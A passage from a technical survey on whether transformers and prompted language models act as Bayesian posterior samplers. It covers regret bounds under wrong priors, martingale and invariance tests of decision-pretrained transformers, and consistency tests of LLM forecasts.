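For 500 rounds the bound is $500{,}000\,\varepsilon$, so keeping it to 50 requires the two priors to agree to within $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. Simchowitz and colleagues give a worst-case example in which the wrong prior reduces reward by about $T^2\varepsilon/2$, so the dependence on $T^2$ can't be removed in general. Their example has far more arms than rounds, and a bandit with five arms may be much less sensitive.

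Unlike the bound with $C$, this one still works when the prior leaves out a task entirely. Suppose $\rho'$ omits a task that has probability 0.0001 under $\rho$ and is otherwise right. Then $C$ is infinite, but $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and the bound is 50. However, the guarantee holds only on average over $\rho$. The agent could lose all 500 on the omitted task, and this would add only 0.05 to the average.

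The theorem extends to other algorithms whose action probabilities change at most in proportion to changes in the posterior. It doesn't cover an agent that always takes the most probable action, because a shift in the posterior from 0.501 to 0.499 reverses that agent's choice.

For bandits with rewards of 0 or 1 and independent Beta priors, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that about $|\mathcal{A}|^2/\varepsilon^2$ sample tasks are enough to learn the prior accurately, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the prior. With five arms and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, that is about 2.5 billion tasks, even though the learner knows the form of the prior and has only ten numbers to estimate. Much rougher estimates can still help. In a simulation with six arms, correlated rewards and ten rounds per task, an agent that estimated the means and correlations from 5,000 exploratory tasks came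 close to one that knew the true prior, while an agent that estimated only the means levelled off at a much lower reward.

### A wrong posterior under the right prior

Even with the right prior, exact updating is often too expensive, and a trained network only approximates it. Phan and colleagues ask whether a small error in the posterior, at most $\epsilon$ in every round, still allows sublinear regret. They measure the error by the $\alpha$-divergence between the true posterior $\Pi$ and the approximation $Q$, with densities $\pi$ and $q$:

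$$D_\alpha(\Pi,Q)=\frac{1-\int\pi(m)^\alpha q(m)^{1-\alpha}\,dm}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

As $\alpha\to1$, the divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi,Q)$, which is infinite if $Q$ rules out something that is possible under the posterior. As $\alpha\to0$, it becomes the reverse divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q,\Pi)$, which can be finite in that case but is infinite if $Q$ includes something that the posterior rules out. They prove with two counterexamples that the answer to their question is no for every $\alpha$.

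In the first counterexample, the agent explores too much. Suppose arm 1 is better, and in every round the approximation divides the posterior probability of "arm 1 is better" by a constant $r>1$ and moves the remainder to "arm 2 is better". Then $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi,Q)$ is at most $\ln r$, but the agent pulls arm 2 with probability at least $1-1/r$, however much it has learned. If $\ln r = 0.01$, this probability is at least about 1% in every round. If the arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the agent loses at least about 0.006 per round on average, or 60 over 10,000 rounds.

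The second explores too little, and it needs a prior under which pulling the worse arm gives no information about which arm is better. Suppose arm 2 pays with probability 0.3 or 0.6, equally likely. Independently of this, arm 1's payout probability is 0.1 lower than arm 2's with probability 0.99, and 0.3 higher with probability 0.01. The approximation deletes every environment in which arm 1 is better and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

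- The agent pulls arm 2 in the first round, because arm 2 is the better arm in every environment that is left.
- The pull is evidence about how well arm 2 pays. It gives no evidence about the difference between the arms, so the true posterior still gives arm 1 a 1% chance of being better.
- The approximation deletes this 1% again, with the same error as before. $\mathrm{KL}(Q,\Pi)$ is $\ln(1/0.99)$, about 0.01, in every round.

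The agent never pulls arm 1. If arm 1 is the better arm, the agent loses 3,000 over 10,000 rounds, and averaged over the prior it loses 30. Both figures grow linearly with $T$. The posterior can't converge on the truth because the agent never collects the data needed for that.

Top-$p$ sampling, a common way to generate text, can cause this problem in language models. It keeps only the most likely outputs up to a chosen total probability, such as 0.95. If a model gave the two arms their exact posterior probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, a cutoff of 0.95 would remove arm 1 in every round.

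### What forced exploration repairs

Phan and colleagues prove that for $\alpha\le0$, explicit exploration restores sublinear regret even if the permitted error is a large constant. In round $t$ the agent picks a uniformly random arm with probability $p_t$, and otherwise samples from the approximate posterior. The probabilities $p_t$ must go to zero so that exploration adds little regret, but their sum must be infinite, as it is for $p_t=1/t$. The proof covers independent Gaussian priors with Gaussian rewards, as well as some bounded priors that rule out no values.

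The agent then pulls every arm infinitely often, so the true posterior concentrates on the best arm. The approximation $Q$ must do the same, because the reverse divergence grows without limit if $Q$ keeps a fixed probability on an arm that the posterior has all but ruled out. The example with arm 1 shows how this begins. Suppose arm 2 succeeds with probability 0.3 and the agent has learned this. One forced success on arm 1 triples the odds that it is better, raising its posterior probability from 1% to about 3%. Giving arm 1 zero probability would now be an error of 0.03, so an approximation that must stay within 0.01 has to give it some probability, and the agent starts pulling it without being forced.

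The theorem shows only that the average loss per round goes to zero, without giving a rate, so it doesn't restore a $\sqrt{T}$ bound. It also doesn't help the agent that explores too much, which keeps pulling the worse arm after the posterior has settled.

The simulations match both parts of the theory. Phan and colleagues ran a two-armed Gaussian bandit for 100 rounds with a misleading prior, and made the posterior either 4.5 times too wide or less than a third of its proper width. Both posteriors led to higher regret than exact Thompson sampling. Forced exploration at rate $1/t$ reduced regret for the narrow posterior but not for the wide one. It also reduced the regret of two practical approximations on a 50-armed bandit. The regret of these approximations also fell when exact Thompson sampling collected their data, which suggests that their main problem was the data they had gathered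 themselves.

A decision-pretrained transformer has the kind of error that forced exploration can't repair. Its cross-entropy loss exceeds the minimum by $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi,Q)$, where $\Pi$ is now the posterior over the best arm and $Q$ is the model's action distribution. A small divergence still permits a fixed rate of wrong pulls, but it prevents the model from abandoning an arm. For example, if the posterior gives arm 1 a 1% chance of being best and the divergence is at most 0.01, the model must pull arm 1 with a probability of at least 0.16%, so it will eventually learn whether arm 1 is best. This holds only if the divergence is small after every history the agent encounters, which training doesn't guarantee.

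### What a language model's task prior could be

Applying any of these theorems to a prompted agent requires its prior, but nobody specified the task mixture of a general-purpose language model. The training text describes gambling, drug trials and card games without listing environments and their probabilities.

Counting task descriptions in the training text wouldn't give the prior, because the prior also depends on the prompt. Under the exact-fit assumption, the relevant prior is the distribution over tasks given the prompt. A prompt that describes the task well helps the agent, because it can give that kind of task a high probability even if such tasks are very rare in the training text. But the same bandit then has a different prior under each wording, which is why experiments with misleading option names are informative.

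One could also try to infer the prior from behaviour. Suppose a prompted model picks each of two arms half the time in the first round. Thompson sampling does this if the arms pay, in an unknown order, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, or with 0.51 and 0.49. So does a model that picks at random without any beliefs about tasks. After a success on arm 1, the three would pick arm 1 with probability 0.8, 0.51 and 0.5, so the second round distinguishes them. But distinguishing richer priors takes more histories, and with two arms and rewards of 0 or 1 there are over a million possible histories of ten rounds. The model's choices may also be inconsistent with every prior, in which case $p$, $C$ and $\varepsilon$ have no meaning for that model.

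### Generalising beyond the training tasks

In small transformers, where the training tasks are known, the learned prior can be broader than the training distribution. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict $y=\langle w,x\rangle+\text{noise}$ from up to 16 examples in the context. Each task is an 8-dimensional vector $w$. The training tasks were a finite set of $N$ vectors drawn from a Gaussian, and new tasks were drawn from the same Gaussian.

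Two exact Bayesian predictors serve as yardsticks. The one that is optimal for the training distribution averages the $N$ known vectors, each with a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-\langle w^{(i)},x_j\rangle\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The one that is optimal for the full Gaussian is ridge regression. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the finite average, so it did very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and it did so much sooner than the finite average did.

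Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). With fewer tasks, more training examples per task brought the network closer to the finite average. With more tasks, the extra examples brought it closer to ridge regression, even though the finite average has a lower training loss. Training a smaller network four times as long didn't move its threshold, which is some evidence that undertraining alone doesn't explain the result. The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, up to 32 dimensions. Adding layers to the smaller network or widening its embeddings also raised the threshold, so a larger model may need more varied tasks before it generalises this way.

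Above the threshold, the exact-fit assumption is false, which benefits the user. A model that fitted its training data exactly would have no guarantee on a new vector $w$, because that vector has prior probability zero. The actual network acts as if it had a Gaussian prior, which covers every vector. The same departure from an exact fit may explain how the decision-pretrained transformer found goals in Dark Room that were absent from its training data.

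These regression results don't establish a regret bound, because the networks predicted an average and chose no actions. Their inputs were also random, whereas an agent's choices determine what it sees. Lin, Bai and Mei found that their bandit networks generalised poorly to shifted reward distributions, so broad generalisation in regression doesn't guarantee the same in decision-making. Raventós and colleagues suggest that language models may solve many tasks unlike their training text, but they also say it is unclear how to sort a text corpus into tasks or measure its diversity. Without such a measure, no one can tell whether a language model is above or below a diversity threshold.

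### When a good average is enough

A defender of the Bayesian bounds can reply that pretraining on a large part of public text probably gives most practical tasks some prior probability. Exact updating then eventually identifies the true task, and a prior that favours common tasks loses less reward on most of them. Someone who runs an agent on thousands of tasks may reasonably care about total reward and accept a few bad runs.

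Liu and Li's rates allow a rough check of this argument. Over 10,000 rounds, a prior that puts 99% on one of two environments has regret of order 10 if that environment is the true one and 1,000 if it isn't, compared with 100 for a roughly even prior. If the favoured environment is the true one in 99% of the user's tasks, the confident prior's average regret is about 20, well below that of the even prior. If the confident prior is wrong in more than about 9% of tasks, its average exceeds 100. The defence therefore depends on how well the model's confidence matches the user's mixture of tasks, and nobody has measured that match for a language model.

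The average also doesn't show how regret is distributed across users. An agent with fixed weights starts every run from the same prior, so a user whose tasks are all of a rare kind incurs high regret on every run, however many came before.

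## Tests for posterior sampling in transformers trained on decision tasks

The regret bounds for decision-pretrained transformers assume that a trained model chooses actions with exactly the same probabilities as a posterior sampler. Researchers cannot read a posterior off a network's weights, but they can test this assumption using only the model's outputs, because the action probabilities of an exact posterior sampler must obey certain rules. In 2026, Chen and colleagues derived two such rules and tested whether small transformers obey them.

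### Two conditions on the action probabilities

Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown parameters of a task. Chen and colleagues call a model a posterior sampler if there are some prior over $\theta$ and some fixed rule $\mathcal{K}(a\mid\theta)$ such that, for every context $D$,

$$\pi(a\mid D)=\int\mathcal{K}(a\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

For Thompson sampling, $\mathcal{K}$ puts all its probability on the best arm for $\theta$. Any prior is allowed, so a model that has learned a prior broader than its training distribution can still qualify.

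One condition concerns the sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that leaves the posterior unchanged when the rest is discarded. In a bandit with Gaussian rewards of known variance $\sigma^2$, let $N_a$ be the number of pulls of arm $a$ and $S_a$ its total reward. Then

$$p(D\mid\mu)\propto\exp\Big\{\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_a\Big(\mu_aS_a-\tfrac12\mu_a^2N_a\Big)\Big\}.$$

The posterior depends on the data only through the counts and totals. A posterior sampler must therefore have the same action probabilities after any two contexts with the same counts and totals, even if the rewards differ in order or in spread around each arm's average. The same holds for rewards of 0 or 1, and for linear bandits, where a similar pair of sums replaces the counts and totals.

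The other condition is the martingale property. By the definition above, $\pi(a\mid D_n)$ is the expected value of $\mathcal{K}(a\mid\theta)$ given the first $n$ rounds. Suppose the model now generates $m$ more rounds from its own predictions. The law of iterated expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a\mid D_{n+m})\mid D_n\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{K}(a\mid\theta)\mid D_{n+m}]\mid D_n\big]=\pi(a\mid D_n).$$

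Simulated data can raise or lower the probabilities, but it leaves them unchanged on average. In the earlier example with the safe arm, arm 2 succeeds with probability 0.8 or 0.1, each equally likely, so a Thompson sampler first picks it with probability 0.5. The predicted success probability for a pull of arm 2 is 0.45. A success would raise the probability of picking arm 2 to 0.889 and a failure would lower it to 0.182, so the average is still $0.45\times0.889+0.55\times0.182=0.5$.

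### How the tests worked

The martingale test requires simulated rewards, but a DPT predicts only actions. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the optimal action and its reward. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in recorded runs of Thompson sampling, so it resembles algorithm distillation with an added reward prediction. All three networks have four layers. The Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits have five arms and up to 500 rounds, and the linear bandits have ten arms and up to 200 rounds.

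To test invariance, Chen and colleagues drew 5,000 new environments with one context each, and altered each context without changing its sufficient statistic. *Sorting* reorders the rounds from lowest reward to highest. *Replacement* replaces each of an arm's rewards with the arm's average reward plus random noise that sums to zero. They didn't use replacement for Bernoulli bandits, whose rewards must be 0 or 1. For the martingale test, they fixed one starting context for each combination of bandit type and data-collection method, and let the model generate 5,000 continuations.

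In both tests they computed the change in each arm's probability and asked whether the average change was zero for all arms at once. The paired Hotelling test does this with the statistic

$$T^2=N\,\bar{z}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bar{z},$$

where $N=5{,}000$, $\bar{z}$ is the vector of average changes with one arm left out, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the changes. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least this large if the true average change is zero. Below 0.05, the test rejects.

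| Model | Invariance tests that reject | Martingale tests that reject |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | Not testable |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Most of these p-values are far below 0.05. The largest in DPT's invariance tests is 0.0002, and many are below $10^{-100}$. GDPT's two exceptions, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094, both occurred in Bernoulli bandits where the model had collected the starting context itself. Five of the other 13 p-values in that group lie between 0.01 and 0.05, which is weak evidence in a set of 15 tests.

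Chen and colleagues also built versions of DPT and DPT′ whose outputs don't depend on the order of the context. In Gaussian bandits, sorting then had no effect, but every replacement and martingale test still rejected. They conclude that sensitivity to order isn't the main cause of the violations.

### What the p-values leave open

With 5,000 samples, a tiny difference is enough for the test to reject. In the five-armed bandits, it rejects once the average change in any one arm's probability exceeds about 0.044 of that change's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.01, an average change of about 0.0004 is significant. Even a p-value below $10^{-300}$ implies only that, for some weighted combination of the arms, the average change is at least about half a standard deviation, or 0.005 if the standard deviation is again 0.01.

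Total variation distance is a better measure of the size of the difference. Chen and colleagues plot this distance between each model's action probabilities and those of Thompson sampling, but they state no values. They report that in Gaussian bandits with given contexts, the distance stays positive for DPT′ and GDPT, although both models lose about as little reward as Thompson sampling. For DPT′, the distance may partly reflect a difference in priors. The true arm means are uniformly distributed, so if the comparison sampler has a Gaussian prior, as in the 2023 experiments, even an ideal DPT′ would differ from it.

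Averaging the changes over environments can also hide large violations. In the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits, the arms are interchangeable, so a model that treats all arm labels alike picks each arm 20% of the time on average, before and after sorting. It would pass the test even if sorting changed its choice in every context. The rejections in these bandits therefore show that the alterations shift the network's average preference among arm labels. This shift violates the condition, but it is weak evidence of how strongly the network responds to order or spread in a typical context.

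The altered contexts are also very unlike the training data. If a random policy collects 50 rounds, the chance that the rewards arrive in ascending order is about $3\times10^{-65}$. The replacement noise has a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for the real rewards. The exact-fit assumption covers these contexts because each is possible in principle, but no network will have trained on anything like them, and no agent will encounter them while it acts. Gentler alterations don't help here because the test relies on averages. When a random policy collects the data, randomly shuffled contexts have the same distribution as the originals, so the average change is zero for any model. A more informative check would shuffle contexts that the agent collected itself and report the average total variation distance between its action probabilities before and after shuffling.

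The invariance condition also assumes, as Chen and colleagues state, that the model's implicit reward distribution has the standard form and does not depend on the context. A Bayesian agent whose prior allowed the arms to drift over time would rightly give recent rewards more weight, and would fail the sorting test. Chen and colleagues argue that the Gaussian reward predictions of DPT′ and GDPT satisfy the assumption by construction. But being Gaussian fixes only the shape of the predicted distribution, and a model that weights recent rewards more heavily can also output a Gaussian.

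### An exact DPT′ also fails the martingale test

DPT′ learns the reward of the *optimal* action, whereas the martingale property requires the reward that the model should expect from the arm it actually pulls. These differ even after perfect training. In the example with the safe arm, suppose an exact DPT′ simulates one round. Half the time it picks the safe arm, and the probability of arm 2 stays at 0.5. Otherwise it picks arm 2 and generates the reward that arm 2 would pay if it were the best arm, which is a success with probability 0.8 instead of 0.45. The expected probability of arm 2 after the round is

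$$0.5\times0.5+0.5\times(0.8\times0.889+0.2\times0.182)\approx0.62.$$

The martingale property requires 0.5. The simulated rewards are too high, so a pulled arm tends to look better than it should. (In the symmetric example with payoffs of 0.8 and 0.2, the errors for the two arms cancel.) The 80 rejections for DPT′ are therefore no evidence that training fell short of an exact fit. The same applies to the martingale tests on the version of DPT′ that ignores order.

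GDPT provides cleaner evidence because it learns the rewards of the arms that were pulled. An exact GDPT would predict a 45% success rate for arm 2 if its reward prediction depends on the chosen arm. Two of the three settings still have complications. In Gaussian bandits, the Thompson sampler that GDPT copies may have a different prior from the environments. In Bernoulli bandits, a reward drawn from a Gaussian is almost never exactly 0 or 1. Linear bandits avoid both problems if the sampler uses the environments' own Gaussian prior. In the linear setting, all 20 of GDPT's martingale tests reject the null hypothesis, with a largest p-value of about 0.0005.

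This is the study's best evidence against exact posterior sampling, but it covers only a few starting contexts and comes from a model trained to copy Thompson sampling. For the original DPT, the only such evidence comes from the invariance tests.

### Comparisons with Bayes-optimal agents

Earlier work reached a more favourable conclusion about a different kind of agent. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained LSTM networks on many randomly drawn tasks, so that the networks learned to adapt through their memory. Four of the tasks were two-armed bandits of 20 rounds, with the reward itself as the training signal. They compared the networks with the Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected discounted reward under the prior. Unlike Thompson sampling, this agent accounts for the information it will gain from each pull and chooses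 its arm deterministically.

The networks earned almost exactly as much as the Bayes-optimal agent over 500 episodes and ten training runs. Mikulik and colleagues didn't compare action probabilities in the bandits, because several policies can be optimal at once. A network could therefore match the optimal agent's reward, as theirs nearly did, and still fail both of the 2026 tests.

Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal states of the LSTM and the Bayes-optimal agent by training a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's. Translating the LSTM's states into Bayes-optimal ones worked well, and the translated states led to nearly the same reward. The reverse translation was less accurate, and they suspect this is because the LSTM stores more than it needs. In a coin-flipping task, for example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads call for the same prediction but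 may leave the LSTM in different states. A network that behaves near-optimally may therefore still have the kind of dependence on order that the sorting test is meant to detect.

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated this analysis on a wider set of tasks, again with recurrent networks. In the two-armed bandit, they also found nearly optimal reward but internal states that didn't match the optimal ones. Networks trained on reward alone fell short in harder tasks. One of these tasks has eleven arms. Of the first ten, one pays 5 and the others pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but its payment reveals the best arm. These networks learned to pull the eleventh arm first but failed to use the information consistently. Networks that also learned to predict observations and rewards found the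 optimal policy.

In the earlier example with 100 arms, an exact posterior sampler would never pull the informative arm. It would lose 18 on average before finding the best arm, whereas an agent that pulled the informative arm first would lose about 4.5. In such a task, a network that behaves less like a posterior sampler can have lower regret.

More recent experiments use transformers and do compare action probabilities. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, built a task in which the agent guesses a hidden answer after using tools that give noisy evidence and carry a penalty. The task is small enough to compute the optimal policy exactly. Before looking at the trained networks, they selected histories in which four candidate policies disagree strongly. They then measured the total variation distance from each network to each candidate on those histories. A network trained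 on the final outcome was closest to the optimal policy, while one rewarded for immediate progress was closest to a rule that looks only one step ahead. The same contrast appeared when they fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on verbal descriptions of the task, and persisted when they reworded the descriptions.

Unlike a p-value, this method measures the size of a discrepancy and compares it with the discrepancies of named alternatives. Wu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that it can only find the nearest candidate on a list. Their list didn't include posterior sampling.

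### Close approximations on prediction tasks

A transformer that only has to predict can come very close to the exact posterior. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a network with 2.67 million parameters that learns an unknown one-to-one mapping from examples, with predictions within a total variation distance of 3% of the exact answer at every position. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) extends the approach to tasks where the network must also infer which type of rule generated the data, and reports errors of 0.009 to 0.12 bits in the entropy of its predictions. On the simpler problem of deciding between two hypotheses, the small transformers in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) compute a quantity that closely tracks the optimal test statistic.

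These fits are impressive, but regret proofs require closer ones. The chain argument keeps the extra regret over 500 rounds below 50 only if the distance is about 75 times smaller than 3%. The data in these tasks also don't depend on the network's own choices.

*Universal priors* (2026) reports that a transformer's estimates were close to the exact Bayesian ones on inputs of the length used in training, but departed from them on longer inputs. There, the estimates matched a calculation that weights each observation by the training length divided by the test length. If a bandit agent trained on 500 rounds did this over 2,000 rounds, each reward would count for a quarter of its usual weight. The agent's beliefs would never become much sharper than after 500 rounds, so it would keep pulling inferior arms at a roughly constant rate and its regret would grow linearly.

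### Low regret without posterior sampling

If a model's action probabilities differ from those of posterior sampling, the equivalence theorem of Lee and colleagues doesn't apply exactly. The regret bound then needs an added term for imitation error, which p-values don't determine. Over 500 rounds of a bandit, the chain argument allows about 250 times as much extra regret as wrong pulls can directly cause, so the actual extra regret may be negligible even where the proof gives no useful guarantee.

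Measured regret can stay low. In Gaussian bandits, GDPT failed every test, but its cumulative regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) reports that its transformers, trained without optimal actions as labels, match standard bandit algorithms and perform as well as DPT. The equivalence theorem doesn't cover these transformers.

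An agent can fail the martingale test and still have the lowest possible Bayesian regret. An agent that maximises expected total reward under the prior has this regret by definition. When one arm is strictly the best choice, the agent picks it with probability 1, but after enough bad results it switches to another. This violates the martingale property, which requires the current probability to equal its expected future value, because a probability of 1 that may later fall has an expected future value below 1.

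Passing both tests doesn't guarantee low regret either. An agent that ignores its context and always picks arms at random has the same action probabilities after every history, so it satisfies both conditions exactly, but its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

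## Tests of Bayesian updating in prompted language models

Researchers who test decision-pretrained transformers know the distribution of tasks the models trained on. Nobody knows the task prior of a prompted language model, so tests of its updating need another source for the correct answer. Some researchers use data so simple that any reasonable prior leads to nearly the same posterior. Others write the prior into the prompt, or compare the model's answers with its earlier ones, although a model can be consistent with its earlier answers and still be wrong about the world.

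### Martingale tests on coins, numbers and patients

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) introduced the martingale test for general-purpose models. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each prompt listed independent observations: coin flips with a heads probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, or short text records of patients in which a symptom raises the chance of a disease from 30% to 70%. The model then continued the list many times.

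If the model's predictions come from a posterior, simulated data must leave them unchanged on average. Let $D$ be the list and $Z_j$ the $j$-th observation. The checks were

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_{n+1}\mid D]=\mathbb{E}[Z_{n+k}\mid D],\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(Z_{j+k+1}-Z_{j+1})\,Z_j\mid D\big]=0,$$

where $n$ is the length of the list and $j>n$. The equation on the left requires a stable average. The one on the right requires an observation to be as strongly related to distant successors as to its neighbour. Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely. Any two of its future flips have a covariance of 0.09, however far apart they are. A model that tends to repeat its last output would have a higher covariance between neighbours, and would fail.

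Falck and colleagues compared each statistic with the range that a real Bayesian model produces. With 50 coin flips in the prompt and continuations of 25, most models stayed within that range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With continuations of 100, models fell outside it more often. On normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated in others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records.

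Long continuations are a harsh test because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small lapses accumulate. If a model departs from Bayesian prediction in 1% of steps, the chance of at least one lapse is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. An agent that plans with a language model as its simulator relies on such continuations, unlike one that learns from real rewards. For RAFA, the planning agent described earlier, the theory can require a lookahead of 68 steps.

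Another of their results bears more directly on regret. A Bayesian's uncertainty about a coin's bias halves when the amount of data quadruples. The uncertainty implied by the continuations of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly, while GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. An agent that sampled from beliefs like GPT-3.5's could abandon a good arm too early and keep pulling bad arms for too long.

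All these estimates come from sampled text. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) argues that sampling artefacts are hard to distinguish from changes in a model's predictions, and instead reads the next-token probabilities directly.

### The same evidence in a different order

A Bayesian who regards observations as interchangeable ignores their order. Transformers receive the position of every token as part of their input, so order can affect their predictions. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, argue that the fair standard is therefore the average over all orderings of the same data. Let $b$ be the correct Bayesian prediction, $q_\pi$ the model's prediction after ordering $\pi$, and $\bar q$ the average of $q_\pi$ over orderings. Then

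$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathrm{KL}(b,q_\pi)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(b,\bar q)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_y b(y)\log\frac{\bar q(y)}{q_\pi(y)}\Big].$$

The left-hand side is the average error of a single ordering. On the right, the divergence from $b$ to $\bar q$ is the error of the averaged prediction, and the remaining nonnegative term is the average extra error from using only one ordering.

The averaged prediction can be very close to the Bayesian one. For coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's averaged prediction was within 0.011 bits of it after 4 observations and within 0.002 bits after 256. Chlon and colleagues also found that the network encodes the sufficient statistic. A linear readout of its activations recovers the number of heads and the number of flips almost perfectly. The model uses these counts to make its prediction. Transplanting the part of the activations that encodes the counts from one prompt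 to another moved the prediction more than 85% of the way to the source prompt's prediction.

Predictions from a single ordering are much less reliable. Chlon and colleagues gave an OpenAI model the same 20 outcomes in different orders, and its predictions for the next outcome had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 200 outcomes, the standard deviation was still about 5 points. After 200 flips of a fair coin, a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior has a posterior standard deviation of only 3.5 points for the coin's bias. So reordering the evidence changes the model's prediction by more than the remaining uncertainty would justify.

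An agent sees its evidence in only one order. Suppose arm 1 is known to give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55, and the evidence so far supports exactly that figure. The model estimates 0.65 for half of all orderings of this evidence and 0.45 for the other half. These estimates average to the correct 0.55, and either one adds only about 0.03 bits of expected log loss per prediction. But an agent that picks the arm with the higher estimate will choose arm 1 after an unfavourable ordering and learn nothing more about arm 2. If its estimate for arm 2 stays at 0.45, it loses an expected 0.05 per round forever. This happens in half of all runs, so expected regret grows linearly even though the model is exactly Bayesian when averaged over orderings.

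The agent could shuffle its history several times and average the resulting predictions. Averaging over $k$ random orderings reduces the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so 16 orderings would reduce a standard deviation of 10 points to 2.5 but require 16 model calls per decision. This is valid in a bandit whose arms never change, but it would be wrong wherever the order of events carries information, as Chlon and colleagues stress.

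Removing positional information is another way to reduce the effect of order. In small transformers that Chlon and colleagues trained without it, the effect vanished. For Qwen2.5-7B, they restarted the position count at each example, which cut the variance due to order by a factor of about 21 and made predictions only slightly worse. The same change ruined performance in a control task where the first example carried special meaning. The decision-pretrained transformers that ignored order still failed the other tests, so order isn't the only problem. Chlon and colleagues say that their results don't show literal posterior distributions in transformers.

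### Biased priors and self-consistency

A wrong prediction can also come from correct updating of a bad prior. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested this with biased coins in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They report that language models often start with a biased prior and then broadly follow Bayesian updates, so most of the error comes from the prior. Suppose a model starts as if it had seen 7 heads in 10 flips. If a fair coin then lands heads in 5 of 10 flips, an exact update puts the probability of heads at 12/20, or 0.6. If it instead lands heads in 50 of 100 flips, the probability is 57/110, about 0.52.

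This is compatible with the failures that Falck and colleagues found, because a model can be roughly right and still fail a test for exact equality. It is also fairly good news for an agent, since the earlier results on wrong priors show that a wrong prior mostly just slows learning if updating is exact. But a designer can't rely on an instruction to correct the prior, because Gupta and colleagues found that evidence in the prompt outweighed explicit statements about the coin's bias. That is sensible if the statement might be mistaken, but a reader who took "this coin lands heads 70% of the time" as certain would never revise it.

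To check updating without knowing the prior, one can ask the model for it. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, elicit a model's prior $\hat p(h)$ over four hypotheses and its likelihood $\hat p(e\mid h)$ for the evidence. Bayes' rule then implies the posterior

$$\frac{\hat p(h)\,\hat p(e\mid h)}{\sum_{h'}\hat p(h')\,\hat p(e\mid h')},$$

and they measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this and the posterior that the model gives when asked. If a model gives two hypotheses a prior of 0.5 each and likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, its posterior for the first should be 0.8. An answer of 0.7 would be inconsistent by about 0.026 nats. As the title of their paper indicates, they find that models don't pass this kind of test consistently.

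Agreement between a model's elicited posteriors and those implied by its elicited priors would not show whether the prior and likelihoods are good, or what happens inside the model. *BASIL* (2025), which makes a similar comparison, uses "belief" only for a model's answers and does not assume that they match an internal state.

### Dutch books within and across conversations

One can check whether a model's answers are probabilities at all before comparing them with Bayes' rule. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by someone's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in forecasts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

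In one conversation, Gemini estimated a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. In another, it estimated an 88% chance that China would not. Anyone who bet on both outcomes at these prices would pay 1.23 and get back exactly 1. Gemini also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas by a certain date, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. It estimated a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but 10% when the question was worded as a death toll in "four figures".

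Filbry and colleagues tried ten scenarios for each of these three kinds of error. When they asked the related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios led to a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and error. When they asked the questions in the same conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. It also fell markedly for Qwen, the oldest of the three models.

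The test counts any deviation from 1 as a failure, so answers that add up to 1.01 fail just like answers that add up to 1.23. The improvement within a conversation is less impressive than it looks, because a model that has just answered 35% can subtract that number from 100% to get its next answer. Consistency within a conversation is still enough for an agent that does all its updating in one growing context, but an agent that spreads its questions over separate model calls may get probabilities that fit no single prior.

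### Twenty questions and invented proteins

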